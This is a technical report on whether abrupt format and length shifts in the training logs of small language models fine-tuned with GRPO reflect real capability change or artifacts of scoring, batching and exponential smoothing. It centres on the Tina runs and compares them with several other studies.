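# Sudden reward and format shifts in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of small language models: real change or artifact

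## How small reasoning models are trained with rewards, and what the logs record

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of a language model. The model writes answers to questions, a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers use it mainly to improve reasoning in mathematics and programming, in both large models and small ones with one or two billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers). At every step the training software records the share of answers that are right, the share that follow a required layout, and the average answer length, and sometimes one of these values changes abruptly.

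*Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2026) presents typical training logs for a family of 1.5-billion-parameter models. The format curve climbs, then peaks or becomes unstable, while the accuracy curve changes gradually, with no matching bend. The problem is to tell whether such a break reflects a new ability, a change in how the model formats its answers, or the way people smooth, score and select the data.

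Wang and colleagues call the break a "phase transition". In physics, the term describes changes such as freezing, where a tiny change in temperature turns one state of matter into another. In the strict theory, some measurable property of an infinitely large system jumps or diverges at that point. Machine-learning authors use the term more loosely. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply it to qualitative shifts in behaviour or internal structure, without assuming that these are discontinuous. In this report, it means an abrupt change in a training curve, whatever its cause.

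### One training step

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers of chat models had mostly scored answers with a reward model, a second network that predicts human preferences. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verification function that compares a final number with a known answer or runs code against test cases. Wolfe explains in *GRPO++* that the rest of the procedure stays much the same.

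The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, PPO, trains an extra network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with their average.

Suppose the question is the sum of the first twenty odd numbers, which is 400. The model writes four answers: 400, 380, 420 and 399. The verifier gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO then computes an "advantage" for each answer:

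advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gets +1.5 and −0.5, but the difference is unimportant.) The algorithm assigns each answer's advantage to every token, or word fragment, in that answer. It then adjusts the model to make the tokens of the correct answer more probable and those of the other three less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any probability too far in one update, and some versions add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

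If all four answers are right, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. The same happens if all four are wrong. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2026) compares a group with rewards 0, 0, 1, 0 early in training to one with rewards 1, 1, 1, 1 late in training. The logged mean rises from 0.25 to 1.0, while the learning signal disappears.

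When each answer is scored only as right or wrong, the advantages depend only on the share of correct answers in the group, which *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) calls *q*. A correct answer gets an advantage of √((1−*q*)/*q*) and a wrong one gets −√(*q*/(1−*q*)). A single correct answer among sixteen attempts therefore gets +3.87, more than twice the advantage of a single correct answer among four.

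### What earns a reward

The reward combines an accuracy reward, given for a correct final answer, with a format reward, given for layout. In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which popularized this recipe, the format reward requires the model to put its reasoning between "think" tags, and the two rewards count equally. Common implementations score layout as all or nothing. In an example from Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, two completions have the same words, but the one with the closing tag scores 1.0 and the one without it scores 0.0.

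In several of their runs, Wang and colleagues give the accuracy reward a weight of 2 and the format reward a weight of 1. If all four answers to a hard question are wrong and only one has the right tags, the totals are 1, 0, 0, 0. The advantages are +1.73 for the tagged answer and −0.58 for the others, as in the arithmetic example, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. The whole update from that question therefore favors the correct layout, and the 2-to-1 weighting makes no difference. An easy question with four correct answers, only one of them well formatted, gives totals of 3, 2, 2, 2 and the same advantages. Once nearly every answer has the tags, format no longer distinguishes the answers and drops out of the update. It is therefore unsurprising for a format curve to move early and fast while accuracy lags. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports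 that in one open replication, Open-Reasoner-Zero, the format reward typically reached its maximum within about 60 steps.

Completion length is the number of tokens the model writes in response to a prompt. Trainers set a length cap, 3,584 tokens in the Tina settings, and the software truncates anything longer. A truncated answer may lack its final number or its closing tag, so it can lose both rewards.

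Many small-model runs also use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains two small added matrices, *A* and *B*. A layer that originally computed *W*₀*x* then computes *W*₀*x* + *ABx*. A 1,500-by-1,500 weight matrix has 2.25 million numbers, while *A* and *B* together have 96,000 at rank 32. Wang and colleagues suspect that such a small adjustment is well suited to learning a layout and leaves most of the model's knowledge unchanged. This hypothesis about the cause of their curves needs separate evidence.

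### What one logged point is

Each point on a training curve is an average over the answers the model sampled at that step. In the Tina runs, a batch holds 32 answers, four per question, so each point covers eight questions and the next point covers eight different ones. The curve therefore reflects changes in the questions as well as changes in the model.

If a model gets each answer right half the time, its average score over 32 independent answers has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together, and in the extreme case where all four answers to each question are right or wrong together, the standard error is about 18 points. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model trained in the DeepSeek-R1 project, used 32 questions with 16 answers each, which under the same assumptions gives a standard error between 2 and 9 points. Wolfe counts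 small batches among the most common mistakes in GRPO training. Authors usually draw a smoothed line through the raw points, often an exponential moving average (EMA).

Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of the library on which the Tina code builds, logs the mean length of all completions, the mean length of those that ended on their own, and the share that were truncated. If two answers stop at 1,500 tokens and two that would have run to 8,000 are cut off at 3,584, the logged mean for all completions is 2,542 tokens, whereas without the cap it would have been 4,750. A length curve that flattens just below the cap may therefore reflect the cap rather than the model.

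A held-out evaluation tests a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model at one step, on questions that were not in training. Wang and colleagues tested checkpoints every 50 steps in their shorter runs and every 500 in most of the longer ones. They used six fixed benchmarks and allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer, about nine times the training cap. An answer that the log counts as a failure because the software cut it off could therefore succeed in the test, so the training and test curves can disagree even when both are correct. They can also disagree because models overfit to the training questions, a more familiar problem that Wolfe stresses. Held-out scores can be noisy when a benchmark is small. AIME24, a popular mathematics benchmark, has 30 problems, so one lucky answer raises the score by 3.3 points.

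### Pass@1, mean@k and pass@k

Because models sample their answers at random, the same checkpoint scores differently from one evaluation run to the next. Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt. Mean@k averages that rate over k runs, which gives a steadier estimate of the same quantity. The starting model for all the Tina training runs scored 23.33% on AIME24 in one evaluation run and averaged 29.00% over ten.

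Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose a test has two problems, and before training the model solves problem A one time in four and problem B never. Its pass@1 is 12.5%, and its pass@32 is almost exactly 50%, because 32 tries at A nearly always include a success. If the model solves A every time after training but still never solves B, pass@1 quadruples to 50% while pass@32 stays at about 50%. If training instead raised the success rate on B from zero to one in ten, pass@32 would rise to about 98%.

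Pass@k matters in the dispute over whether RLVR gives models new solutions. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence on both sides. When base models get as many attempts as trained ones, the gap between them often shrinks, which suggests that training mostly makes existing solutions more frequent. In other experiments, with longer training or different rewards, trained models reportedly found solutions that sampling from the base model did not. Tu and colleagues also point out that papers commonly give the trained model many attempts and the base model few, which makes extra search look like a better model. Pass@k is also a poor measure where guessing is easy, since blind guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test gives a pass@16 of 99%.

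### Three readings of a jump

In a capability change, the model solves problems it could not solve before, regardless of answer format or scoring method. In a format shift, the model writes differently but solves problems no better. An artifact is a feature of the curve or score that logging, smoothing, scoring or selection produced without any change in the model.

| | Capability change | Format shift | Artifact |
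|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | Accuracy reward rises in the unsmoothed values and stays up | Format reward or length moves; accuracy moves little, or only because the scorer can now read the answers | The jump is missing from the unsmoothed values, or falls where someone changed a setting |
| Held-out accuracy | Rises between checkpoints under one fixed scorer | Flat if the scorer ignores layout | Flat once one rule scores all checkpoints |
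| Pass@k | Rises even at large k, on problems the base model never solved | Flat at large k if the scorer ignores layout | Flat under the same rule and the same k |
| Repeated runs | Recurs with new random seeds, perhaps at another step | Recurs under the same reward, but can depend on settings | Lucky picks vanish; scoring faults recur every time |

The model in the two-problem example, which came to solve A every time, does not fit any of the columns exactly. It became more reliable at something it could already do. This is a real and often useful improvement, but it is not a capability change in the strict sense. An accuracy curve alone is not enough to distinguish greater reliability from a capability change.

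A result that repeats across seeds can also be an artifact, because a faulty scoring rule affects every run in the same way. *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models*, by lewtun, describes a case from Open R1, Hugging Face's project to reproduce DeepSeek-R1. The team could not get DeepSeek's small distilled models, including the one on which the Tina runs are built, to earn the format reward, while other models earned it almost immediately. The chat template already put the opening think tag in the prompt, but the scoring function looked for it in the completion. Every seed would have shown a format reward near zero, and correcting the rule would have made the reward jump without any change in the model. In the same discussion, a team member reported that a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to earn both the accuracy and format rewards when the learning rate warmed up gradually.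 Without the warm-up, it learned accuracy faster, but its format reward stayed at zero. A real format shift can therefore depend on a training setting unrelated to format.

One run can show more than one of these. Suppose a model starts putting its answers in the box that the scorer reads, which is a format shift. The accuracy reward jumps even though the model solves no more problems than before, so the jump is an artifact of the scoring rule. But GRPO can now reinforce correct answers that used to score zero, and a few hundred steps later the model may start solving problems that it never solved before.

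## Sudden shifts reported in training logs

The Tina runs are the best-documented case of a sudden shift in a small model's training curves. Wang and colleagues trained on eight datasets with nearly the same settings and released their code, logs and checkpoints. Their paper has two versions, one from April 2025 and one in the 2026 proceedings of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The versions differ on what happens to answer length at the shift.

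### The Tina runs

Every run starts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek-AI had trained to imitate the long worked solutions of its much larger R1 model. The model could therefore reason step by step before the first update. Wang and colleagues added rank-32 LoRA matrices to its query, key, value and dense layers and trained these matrices with GRPO.

Two choices by Wang and colleagues make the updates larger than usual. LoRA software multiplies the added matrices by alpha divided by rank, and they set alpha to 128, which makes this factor 4 instead of the conventional 2. They also stretched the learning-rate schedule. The rate climbs to one millionth during a warm-up, then falls along a cosine curve that would reach its minimum only after twice the length of the run, so training ends with the rate still at roughly half its peak. Both choices were meant to speed up learning,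 but large updates late in training are also a common cause of unstable training curves.

Prompts are limited to 512 tokens and answers to 3,584, which the paper's main text rounds down to 3,000. With four answers per question and 32 answers per step, one pass through a dataset of 7,000 questions takes 7,000 × 4 / 32 = 875 steps. Wang and colleagues used two GPUs and capped spending at $100 per experiment, and their checkpoints on the largest datasets end well before one full pass. The OpenR1 checkpoints, for instance, stop at step 3,500 of 11,716.

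The rewards vary more than the other settings because Wang and colleagues copied them from the open projects that supplied the data. Most runs weight accuracy and format 2 to 1. The Open-RS3 runs replace plain accuracy with a "cosine" reward that also depends on length. Under Open R1's definition, a short correct answer scores higher than a long correct one, and a long wrong answer is penalized less than a short wrong one. The STILL-3 run combines accuracy with a length reward and has no format reward. The OpenR1 and OpenThoughts runs weight seven components equally: accuracy, cosine, format, length, a count of tags, a check for visible reasoning steps, and a penalty for repetition.

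Wang and colleagues published curves for 18 runs and see a turning point in ten of them. (Dr. GRPO, in the table, is a variant of GRPO that corrects a bias toward long answers.)

| Run | Steps in one pass | Rewards | Turning point | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 5,039 | Accuracy, format | Yes | Step 1,000 |
| STILL-3 | 3,740 | Accuracy, length | Yes | Step 2,000 |
| II-Thought | 6,660 | Not listed | Yes | Step 1,500 |
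| Open-RS1 | 2,327 | Accuracy, format | Yes | Step 800 |
| Open-RS2 | 875 | Accuracy, format | Yes | Step 450 |
| Open-RS3 | 875 | Cosine, format | Yes | Step 500 |
| Open-RS3 with Dr. GRPO | 875 | Cosine, format | Yes | Step 150 |
| Open-RS3 with a 10,000-token cap | 875 | Not listed | Yes | Step 350 |
| OpenR1 | 11,716 | Seven components | Yes | Step 1,500, after the turn |
| OpenThoughts | 8,259 | Seven components | Yes | Step 2,500, after the turn |
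| LIMR (seven runs) | 174 | Accuracy, format | No | Steps 50 to 150 |
| Open-RS3, format-only | 875 | Format-related components | No | Step 850 |

### The turning point and the proposed explanation

Wang and colleagues define a phase transition as a "sharp, distinct turning point in format-related metrics" with no matching change in the accuracy reward. These metrics are mainly the format reward and completion length. Completion length often reverses direction around the turning point, which a dashed line marks on the plots.

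They also claim that the checkpoint with the best held-out score "consistently occurs just prior to or around" the turning point. If this were reliable, anyone could watch the format curve and stop training when it turned, without running benchmark tests.

Wang and colleagues call their explanation the rapid format adaptation hypothesis. They suspect that LoRA is well suited to learning a layout. Under this hypothesis, the reward favors answers with a particular, checkable structure, so early training teaches the model to lay out knowledge it already has as effective reasoning, and held-out accuracy rises. Once the model has learned the structure, further optimization for it makes the format curve unstable and either fails to improve reasoning or harms it. As support, Wang and colleagues plot training compute against benchmark scores. Tina models trained with more compute tend to score lower,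 while models with full-parameter training tend to score higher with more compute.

The hypothesis is plausible, but the published runs do not isolate LoRA as the cause. The full-parameter models are compared on scores but not on training curves, so there is no control run to show whether the turn would also occur without LoRA. Wang and colleagues varied the learning rate and the LoRA rank (from 4 to 64), but only on LIMR, the one dataset where no run has a turning point.

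The STILL-3 run is hard to reconcile with the narrow form of the hypothesis. It has a turning point but no format reward, so the model cannot have saturated a reward for layout. The run still fits if length counts as a format-related metric, as it does for Wang and colleagues. But "format" then covers both the tags around an answer and the length of the model's reasoning, which can change for different reasons.

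The main example in the 2026 version, which shows the Open-RS3 run and its Dr. GRPO variant, also has a measurement problem because it plots the cosine reward in place of accuracy. When answers become shorter, correct ones earn more reward and wrong ones lose more, and these effects partly cancel. The curve can therefore stay smooth while length changes sharply, whether or not accuracy changes. The Open-RS1 and Open-RS2 plots use plain accuracy, so they are better evidence that accuracy has no bend matching the change in length.

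### How consistent the pattern is

In April 2025, Wang and colleagues wrote that completion length "frequently reaches a minimum" around the turning point. The 2026 version changes "minimum" to "maximum" without comment. Each wording may fit its own illustration, which shows Open-RS1 and Open-RS2 in the April version and the Open-RS3 pair in the 2026 version. Neither version lists which runs reached a minimum and which reached a maximum.

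If answers are shortest when the format reward peaks, a simple explanation is that fewer answers hit the length cap, so more reach their closing tag. If answers are longest at that point, the cap should be lowering the format reward, and the peak needs another explanation.

By Wang and colleagues' own reading, the claim about the best checkpoint holds in eight of the ten runs with a turn. In the other two, OpenR1 and OpenThoughts, the best checkpoint comes after the turn. These two runs have the largest datasets and the seven-part reward, and either could explain the difference. The eight runs that fit the claim are not fully independent, because four use the same 7,000 questions and the DeepScaleR questions include material from STILL-3.

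"Around" is imprecise here too, because the tested checkpoints in the DeepScaleR, STILL-3 and II-Thought runs are 500 steps apart. The true best step could be a few hundred steps before or after the reported one. In the eight agreeing runs, the best checkpoints range from step 150 to step 2,000. If the turning points are close to these checkpoints, they don't occur at a common step number or fraction of the data.

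None of the seven LIMR runs has a turn. Wang and colleagues suggest that the runs are too short to tell, because the dataset has about 1,400 questions. They may be right, but the Dr. GRPO run's best checkpoint is at step 150, so by their rule its turn should come at about that step or soon after. The LIMR plots extend well past that, to 300 or 400 steps. The LIMR runs use a different algorithm and different questions, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

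More basically, neither version gives a rule for locating the turning point, such as a formula, threshold or time window, or lists the steps marked by the dashed lines. The text describes a sharp turn, while the figure legend describes the step where the metrics "start to destabilize". These can be different steps, because a curve can peak long before it becomes unstable. The turning point can also be a peak or instability in format and, across the two versions, a minimum or a maximum in length. Any noisy curve that does not rise to the very end has a maximum somewhere, so without a rule it is hard to say what would count as a run with no turn.

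The public logs allow a better test. One could define the turn as the first step where the smoothed format reward has fallen 0.1 below its earlier peak and stays there for 50 steps. One could then check whether length reverses within, say, 50 steps of the turn. The exact numbers matter less than fixing them before looking at the benchmark scores, because the published plots mark the turning point and the best checkpoint with adjacent lines, and anyone placing one by eye could be influenced by the other.

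Such a check would also have to reconcile the step numbers. The axis of the Open-RS3 plots runs to about 1,250, although one pass takes 875 steps and the last tested checkpoint is at 850. In the long-cap run, the axis is labeled only to 600, although checkpoints go up to 850. Some runs may have continued after the last test, and some plots may leave out the end of a run. The logging software and the checkpoint files may also count steps differently, in which case the distance between the two lines on a plot would mean little.

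### The two ablations

Wang and colleagues added two ablations of the Open-RS3 run in the 2026 version. Each ablation changes one part of the set-up to see whether an effect still appears.

In the long-cap run, Wang and colleagues raised the length cap to 10,000 tokens to test whether the cap causes the turn. The turn still occurred, although completion length peaked at about 4,000 tokens, far below the new cap. They conclude that the turn is a robust feature of LoRA training and does not come from a tight cap.

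This conclusion depends on a setting that Wang and colleagues do not report for that run. The generation engine, the software that produces the answers during training, has its own limit on the combined length of prompt and answer, which is 4,608 tokens in the common settings. That leaves 4,096 tokens for the answer after a 512-token prompt, or 4,508 after a 100-token prompt. If they did not change this limit, the effective cap on answers rose from 3,584 tokens to between about 4,100 and 4,500, well short of 10,000. A peak at 4,000 would then suggest that the cap was limiting answer length after all.

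The settings tables have no row for the long-cap run, and the text does not mention a change to the engine's limit, so the question remains open. The completion lengths give some support to Wang and colleagues because they are batch averages. For an average of 4,000 tokens under a limit of 4,100 to 4,500, nearly all 32 answers would have to reach the limit or come close to it, which is possible in a batch of hard questions but would be surprising as a regular event. If the longest single completion in the log exceeds 4,608 tokens, Wang and colleagues must have raised the limit.

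The other ablation removed the accuracy reward and kept only the format-related rewards. The individual rewards and completion length still changed during training, but Wang and colleagues saw no sharp turn. They infer that the turn results from fast format learning interacting with the pressure to answer correctly.

The two runs may differ in more than the accuracy reward. The original run has two rewards, cosine and format. The plots for the format-only run show five: format, length, reasoning steps, repetition penalty and tag count. If all five were part of the reward, Wang and colleagues removed the cosine reward and added four others. The tag count reward gives partial credit where the plain format reward gives none, which could by itself smooth the format curve.

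In Open R1's public code, only correct answers can earn a positive score from the length reward function. If Wang and colleagues used that function unchanged, the model still received a weak accuracy signal.

The disappearance of the turn is also a single observation, since Wang and colleagues report one training run per configuration. The seven LIMR runs lack a turn even though they include an accuracy reward. Repeating the original and format-only runs with several seeds each, changing only the cosine component, would provide much stronger evidence.

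### Fast early rises in other small models

Four other studies describe training curves of small models under GRPO. In most of them, reward or accuracy rises quickly at first and then more slowly. This early rise is a different event from the Tina turn, which comes later and involves format and length.

Dang and Ngo trained the original Open-RS models in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (2025), and Wang and colleagues reused their data and rewards. Dang and Ngo started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but updated all its weights instead of using LoRA. Performance still improved rapidly in the first 50 to 100 steps of all three experiments, so a fast start does not require LoRA.

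The most explicit claim about distinct phases comes from Nimmaturi, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models*. They trained four models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using LoRA on compressed (quantized) weights. In all four, they saw the reward follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly in the first tenth of training and steeply in the second tenth, then levelling off. They too call the changes between phases "phase transitions", but they mean changes in how fast the total reward rises, and their curve never reverses.

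They fitted one formula to all four models:

R(*t*) = α·*r*₀ + β·*s* + γ / (1 + exp(−δ(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *t* is the fraction of training completed, *r*₀ the starting reward and *s* the model size in billions of parameters. The last term produces the S-shape, with steepness δ = 39.875 and midpoint *t*₀ = 0.1. With these values, the curve has completed 2% of its rise at the start, 50% at *t* = 0.1 and 98% at *t* = 0.2. So half of the rise falls in what Nimmaturi and colleagues describe as the slow phase. Growth is fastest at *t* = 0.1, but their text puts the inflection point at about 0.2.

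The height of the curve is a bigger problem. The fitted γ is 0.401, so the whole S-shaped rise adds only 0.4 reward units, while the 8-billion-parameter model levels off at about 20.8. Most of that height comes from β·*s*, which is 2.5 × 8 = 20 from the first step. According to the formula, the model would begin training about 20 units above its own starting reward. Unless the quantities are in different units, the printed formula cannot describe the curves it was meant to fit.

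The same paper also proposes a power law, in which the remaining distance to the maximum reward shrinks in proportion to the step number raised to the power −0.3. About 75% of the gain is then complete by step 100 and 87% by step 1,000. A power law is steepest at the start, so it has no slow first phase. Nimmaturi and colleagues report that both curves match the data closely, especially on the plateau. Their evidence therefore supports an early rise followed by a long plateau more strongly than it supports a slow phase before the rise. Wang and colleagues warmed up the learning rate over the first tenth of training, which could also produce a slow start of about that length.

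Nimmaturi and colleagues plot only total reward, so their curves cannot show whether the models learned the output format or the mathematics first. Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) track accuracy and reward separately in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*. They used LoRA to train three models, including the one used in the Tina runs, on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice science and programming, with two random seeds each. On GSM8K, most of the improvement in both accuracy and reward came within about 500 steps. They describe rapid improvement followed by diminishing returns, with no sudden jump.

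On the science questions, reward rose substantially while held-out accuracy changed only modestly, probably because of the scoring scheme. A correct choice earns 2 points, and a model can earn another 1.5 by naming a valid option and following the layout. It can therefore raise its reward considerably without answering more questions correctly.

The programming runs are harder to explain by rapid format adaptation. After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model rarely produced well-formed reasoning tags or put its answer in answer tags, yet it made the largest gains of the three models on programming benchmarks. Wang and colleagues started from the same model and also used LoRA and GRPO. The result counts against a narrow version of the hypothesis, in which the model needs to learn the tags themselves. However, the model did reliably mark off its code so that the scorer could extract it,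 which is itself a kind of format. The 512-token cap may also have cut off many answers before the model could write the closing tags.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) shows how much a rise can depend on the starting point and on how it is measured. Hou trained OLMo-2-0425-1B, a 1-billion-parameter base model, on GSM8K for 200 steps with two seeds. Each step used 256 answers, eight times as many as in the Tina runs. The prompt contained three worked examples in the required layout, and about 98% of answers followed that layout at the start. Accuracy more than doubled, from 21.4% to 47.0% with one seed and from 22.9% to 50.3% with the other, while the share of answers that followed the layout fell to about 93%. Format had almost no room to improve, so nearly all the improvement was in accuracy, whereas in the Tina account format changes first and accuracy follows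 slowly.

These percentages come from answers sampled at random, as in training. Hou also tested greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. With the first seed, greedy accuracy rose from 42.3% to 52.0%, a gain of about 10 points, compared with 26 points under sampling. In the same run, entropy per token, which measures the randomness of the model's word choices, fell from 0.72 to about 0.11 in the first 120 steps. Much of the rise under sampling therefore seems to come from the model more consistently giving answers it already favored. A training log would show the larger rise because it records sampled answers.

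When Hou removed the worked examples and gave the bare question, the base model's accuracy was 0.23%. With one seed, the share of answers in the required box rose from 23% to 69%, and accuracy climbed from zero to 8.9% in 80 steps. The model learned the layout first and then some arithmetic, which resembles the sequence Wang and colleagues propose. With the other seed, accuracy reached only 1.3%. At the start, a batch of 256 answers contained fewer than one correct answer on average, so the direction of learning depended on a few chance successes, and conclusions drawn from a single run would have depended on the seed.

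### Reversals of length

Completion length in Hou's standard run grew from 107 to 136 tokens with one seed and from 106 to 126 with the other, with no reported reversal. The cap was 512 tokens, so the average had room to move in either direction. This is a useful counterexample to any general claim that GRPO makes length reverse direction. We can infer little from it about the Tina models, which write answers more than ten times as long and already produced extended reasoning before this training.

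Ghosh and colleagues used a model closer to Tina's, but with less similar settings. On GSM8K, their version of the Tina starting model wrote 450 to 500 tokens on average, under a cap of 512. Many answers must have reached the cap, and they do report persistent truncation, especially early on. The two larger models averaged 150 to 180 tokens, with almost no truncation. Because the smaller model's average was already so near the cap, its length curve could not rise to a visible maximum, so we can't conclude anything about length from the absence of a Tina-style turn in its log.

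Neither study reproduces the joint turn in format and length, but neither was well suited to do so. Hou's model could already produce the format, and the cap in the study by Ghosh and colleagues limited the length of the relevant model's answers. A fair replication would start from the Tina base model, use a cap well above the typical answer length, and record format, length and truncation separately.

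### Late declines

Wang and colleagues describe the accuracy reward in their training logs as drifting gradually, but the DeepScaleR run had a late decline, meaning a fall in accuracy after an earlier peak. Its average held-out score across six benchmarks fell from 48.4% at step 1,000 to 34.5% at step 2,500, then partly recovered. A drop this large is hard to attribute to chance and suggests that the model itself became worse for a time. It also weakens the claim that the shift was confined to format and length, at least in this run.

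Dang and Ngo also found that performance declined in their full-parameter runs after rapid early gains. They attribute the decline to over-optimization under a fixed length limit. Mixing easy and hard problems helped, and the cosine reward made training more stable but with a lower peak. Dang and Ngo used the same data and rewards as Wang and colleagues, so their results make it less likely that late instability is peculiar to LoRA. The results also suggest the length limit as a possible cause, which the long-cap ablation was supposed to rule out.

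In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model's performance fell during the programming runs as its output probabilities moved further from those of the starting model. They interpret this as mode collapse, in which a model settles on a narrow set of superficially rewarding answers. The smaller models did not show the same drop, so the effect depended on the model as well as the task.

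Random variation can produce milder declines. In Hou's standard setup, greedy accuracy with one seed peaked at 55.3% at step 150 and finished 3.3 points lower. With the other seed, it peaked at 53.6% at the last evaluation. Only the seed differed, so a single run could not have shown whether 200 steps was too many.

Hou also obtained a much clearer peak and fall by tripling the standard learning rate. Accuracy reached 47.8% by step 30, then dropped to 37.2% by step 80. At the standard rate it was 52.6% at step 80, and at about a third of that rate it was still climbing. Hou describes the fall as divergence, meaning that the updates had become too large for stable training. This explanation is worth testing on the Tina runs, where an enlarged LoRA factor and a stretched schedule keep the updates large until the end. Rerunning Open-RS2 or DeepScaleR at several learning rates would show whether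 the turn moves, weakens or disappears.

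## What smoothing and averaging do to a training curve

Wang and colleagues marked their turning points on smoothed curves. They applied an exponential moving average (EMA) "with factor 0.1" to the raw values from the training logs and plotted the raw points behind the line. Smoothing makes a noisy log easier to read, but it also makes changes appear later, shrinks spikes and can make noise look like a trend. The size of each effect can be calculated from the EMA formula.

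### The exponential moving average

*s*ₜ = *a*·*x*ₜ + (1 − *a*)·*s*ₜ₋₁

Here *x*ₜ is the raw value at step *t*, *s*ₜ is the smoothed value, and *a* is the weight on the new raw value. With *a* = 0.1, each smoothed value is 10% the new raw value and 90% the previous smoothed value. The newest raw value therefore has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on back to the start of the run.

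If the format reward jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 in a single step and stays there, the smoothed line rises to only 0.26 at the first update and 0.31 at the second. It reaches 0.59 after 10 updates, which is 65% of the jump, and 0.74 after 22 updates, which is 90%. An instant change therefore looks like a rise that starts steeply and levels off, much like an ordinary learning curve. A real rise spread over ten or twenty steps would produce a similar line, so the reader needs the raw points to distinguish the two.

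On a steady trend, the smoothed curve lags the raw one by (1 − *a*)/*a* steps, which is 9 steps at *a* = 0.1. With this *a*, if the raw curve rises in a straight line and then falls at the same rate, the smoothed peak comes 6 steps after the real one. The delay grows to about 21 steps if the fall is nine times slower than the rise, and shrinks to about one step if it is nine times faster.

A delay of a few steps can matter a great deal if something else is changing quickly. The forum post *Explanation for use of `debias_loss`* gives an example from a learning-rate sweep, a short test that raises the learning rate with every batch to find the rate with the lowest loss. The minimum was at a learning rate of about 0.2 in the raw data and about 2.0 after smoothing.

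Smoothing mostly removes an isolated spike. With a weight of *a* = 0.1 on the newest batch, a batch that scores 0.6 above its neighbors raises the smoothed line by 0.06. The remaining rise then shrinks by a tenth at each step. Smoothing also reduces the standard deviation of independent noise to √(*a*/(2 − *a*)) of its original value, or 23% at *a* = 0.1. For the accuracy of a Tina batch, this lowers the standard error from 9–18 percentage points to about 2–4.

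The blogger morganredding argues in *Uniform Smoothing Is Better Than Exponential Smoothing* that exponential smoothing is systematically biased on curves with a trend, and prefers a plain average of the points in a fixed window. The bias is real, but it comes mainly from using only past points. A plain average of the last 19 points leaves exactly the same noise as an EMA with *a* = 0.1 and lags a steady trend by the same 9 steps. A window centered on each point removes the lag but shows jumps before they happen. With ten points on either side, a jump at step 400 starts to show at step 390.

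### Two meanings of "factor"

The smoothing number given with a curve can be either weight in the formula. In the code on the help page *Smooth line plots* from Weights & Biases (W&B), which hosts the Tina logs, the EMA setting multiplies the old smoothed value, so a setting of 0.9 corresponds to *a* = 0.1. TensorBoard, another common program for viewing training logs, uses the same formula, according to W&B's *What formula do you use for your smoothing algorithm?*

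| Weight on the new value (*a*) | Dashboard setting | Updates until 90% of a jump is visible | Lag behind a steady trend | Noise that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 steps | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 22 | 9 steps | 23% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 45 | 19 steps | 16% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 230 | 99 steps | 7% |

Wang and colleagues do not say whether their smoothing factor of 0.1 multiplies the new value or the old one. They almost certainly mean the new one, because a factor of 0.1 on the old value would leave 90% of the noise, making the smoothed line hardly worth drawing. If they did mean the old value, smoothing would be an even weaker explanation for the turning points, because the line would follow the raw data almost exactly.

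### How smoothing makes waves out of noise

Raw noise is independent from batch to batch, so a high value in one batch does not help predict the next. After smoothing, neighboring points share most of their data. At *a* = 0.1, the correlation is 0.9 between adjacent smoothed points and still 0.35 between points ten steps apart. The line therefore drifts above its average for a while, then below it, even though the model has not changed.

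Normally distributed noise crosses its mean upward once every 2π/arccos(*r*) steps on average, where *r* is the correlation between neighboring points and the angle is in radians. Raw noise has *r* = 0 and crosses upward every 4 steps on average. Smoothed noise with *r* = 0.9 crosses upward about every 14 steps, so a run of 875 steps contains about 60 irregular waves. The tallest usually reaches 2.5 to 3 standard deviations above the mean. On a smoothed Tina accuracy curve, chance alone would produce a peak roughly 5 to 12 points above the mean.

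Averaging random noise can produce waves that look like real cycles, which statisticians call the Slutsky–Yule effect. Eugen Slutsky demonstrated it in *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes* (1927 in Russian, 1937 in English). He took digits from winning government lottery numbers, summed them in a moving window of ten, and plotted the sums beside an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877. The two curves looked very similar. In *On a Method of Investigating Periodicities in Disturbed Series* (1927), Udny Yule studied a related process in which each value depends on earlier values plus a random shock, like the motion of a pendulum that boys pelt with peas. An exponential moving average (EMA) of pure noise is the simplest process of this kind, but its waves have no regular period because each value depends on only one earlier value.

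Smoothing also makes unrelated curves seem to move together. Over 100 steps, two independent series of raw noise typically have a correlation of about 0.1, positive or negative. After smoothing at *a* = 0.1, the correlation is typically about 0.3. Smoothing could therefore make format and length appear to turn at the same time. These two metrics are also related before smoothing, because they come from the same answers and truncation affects both.

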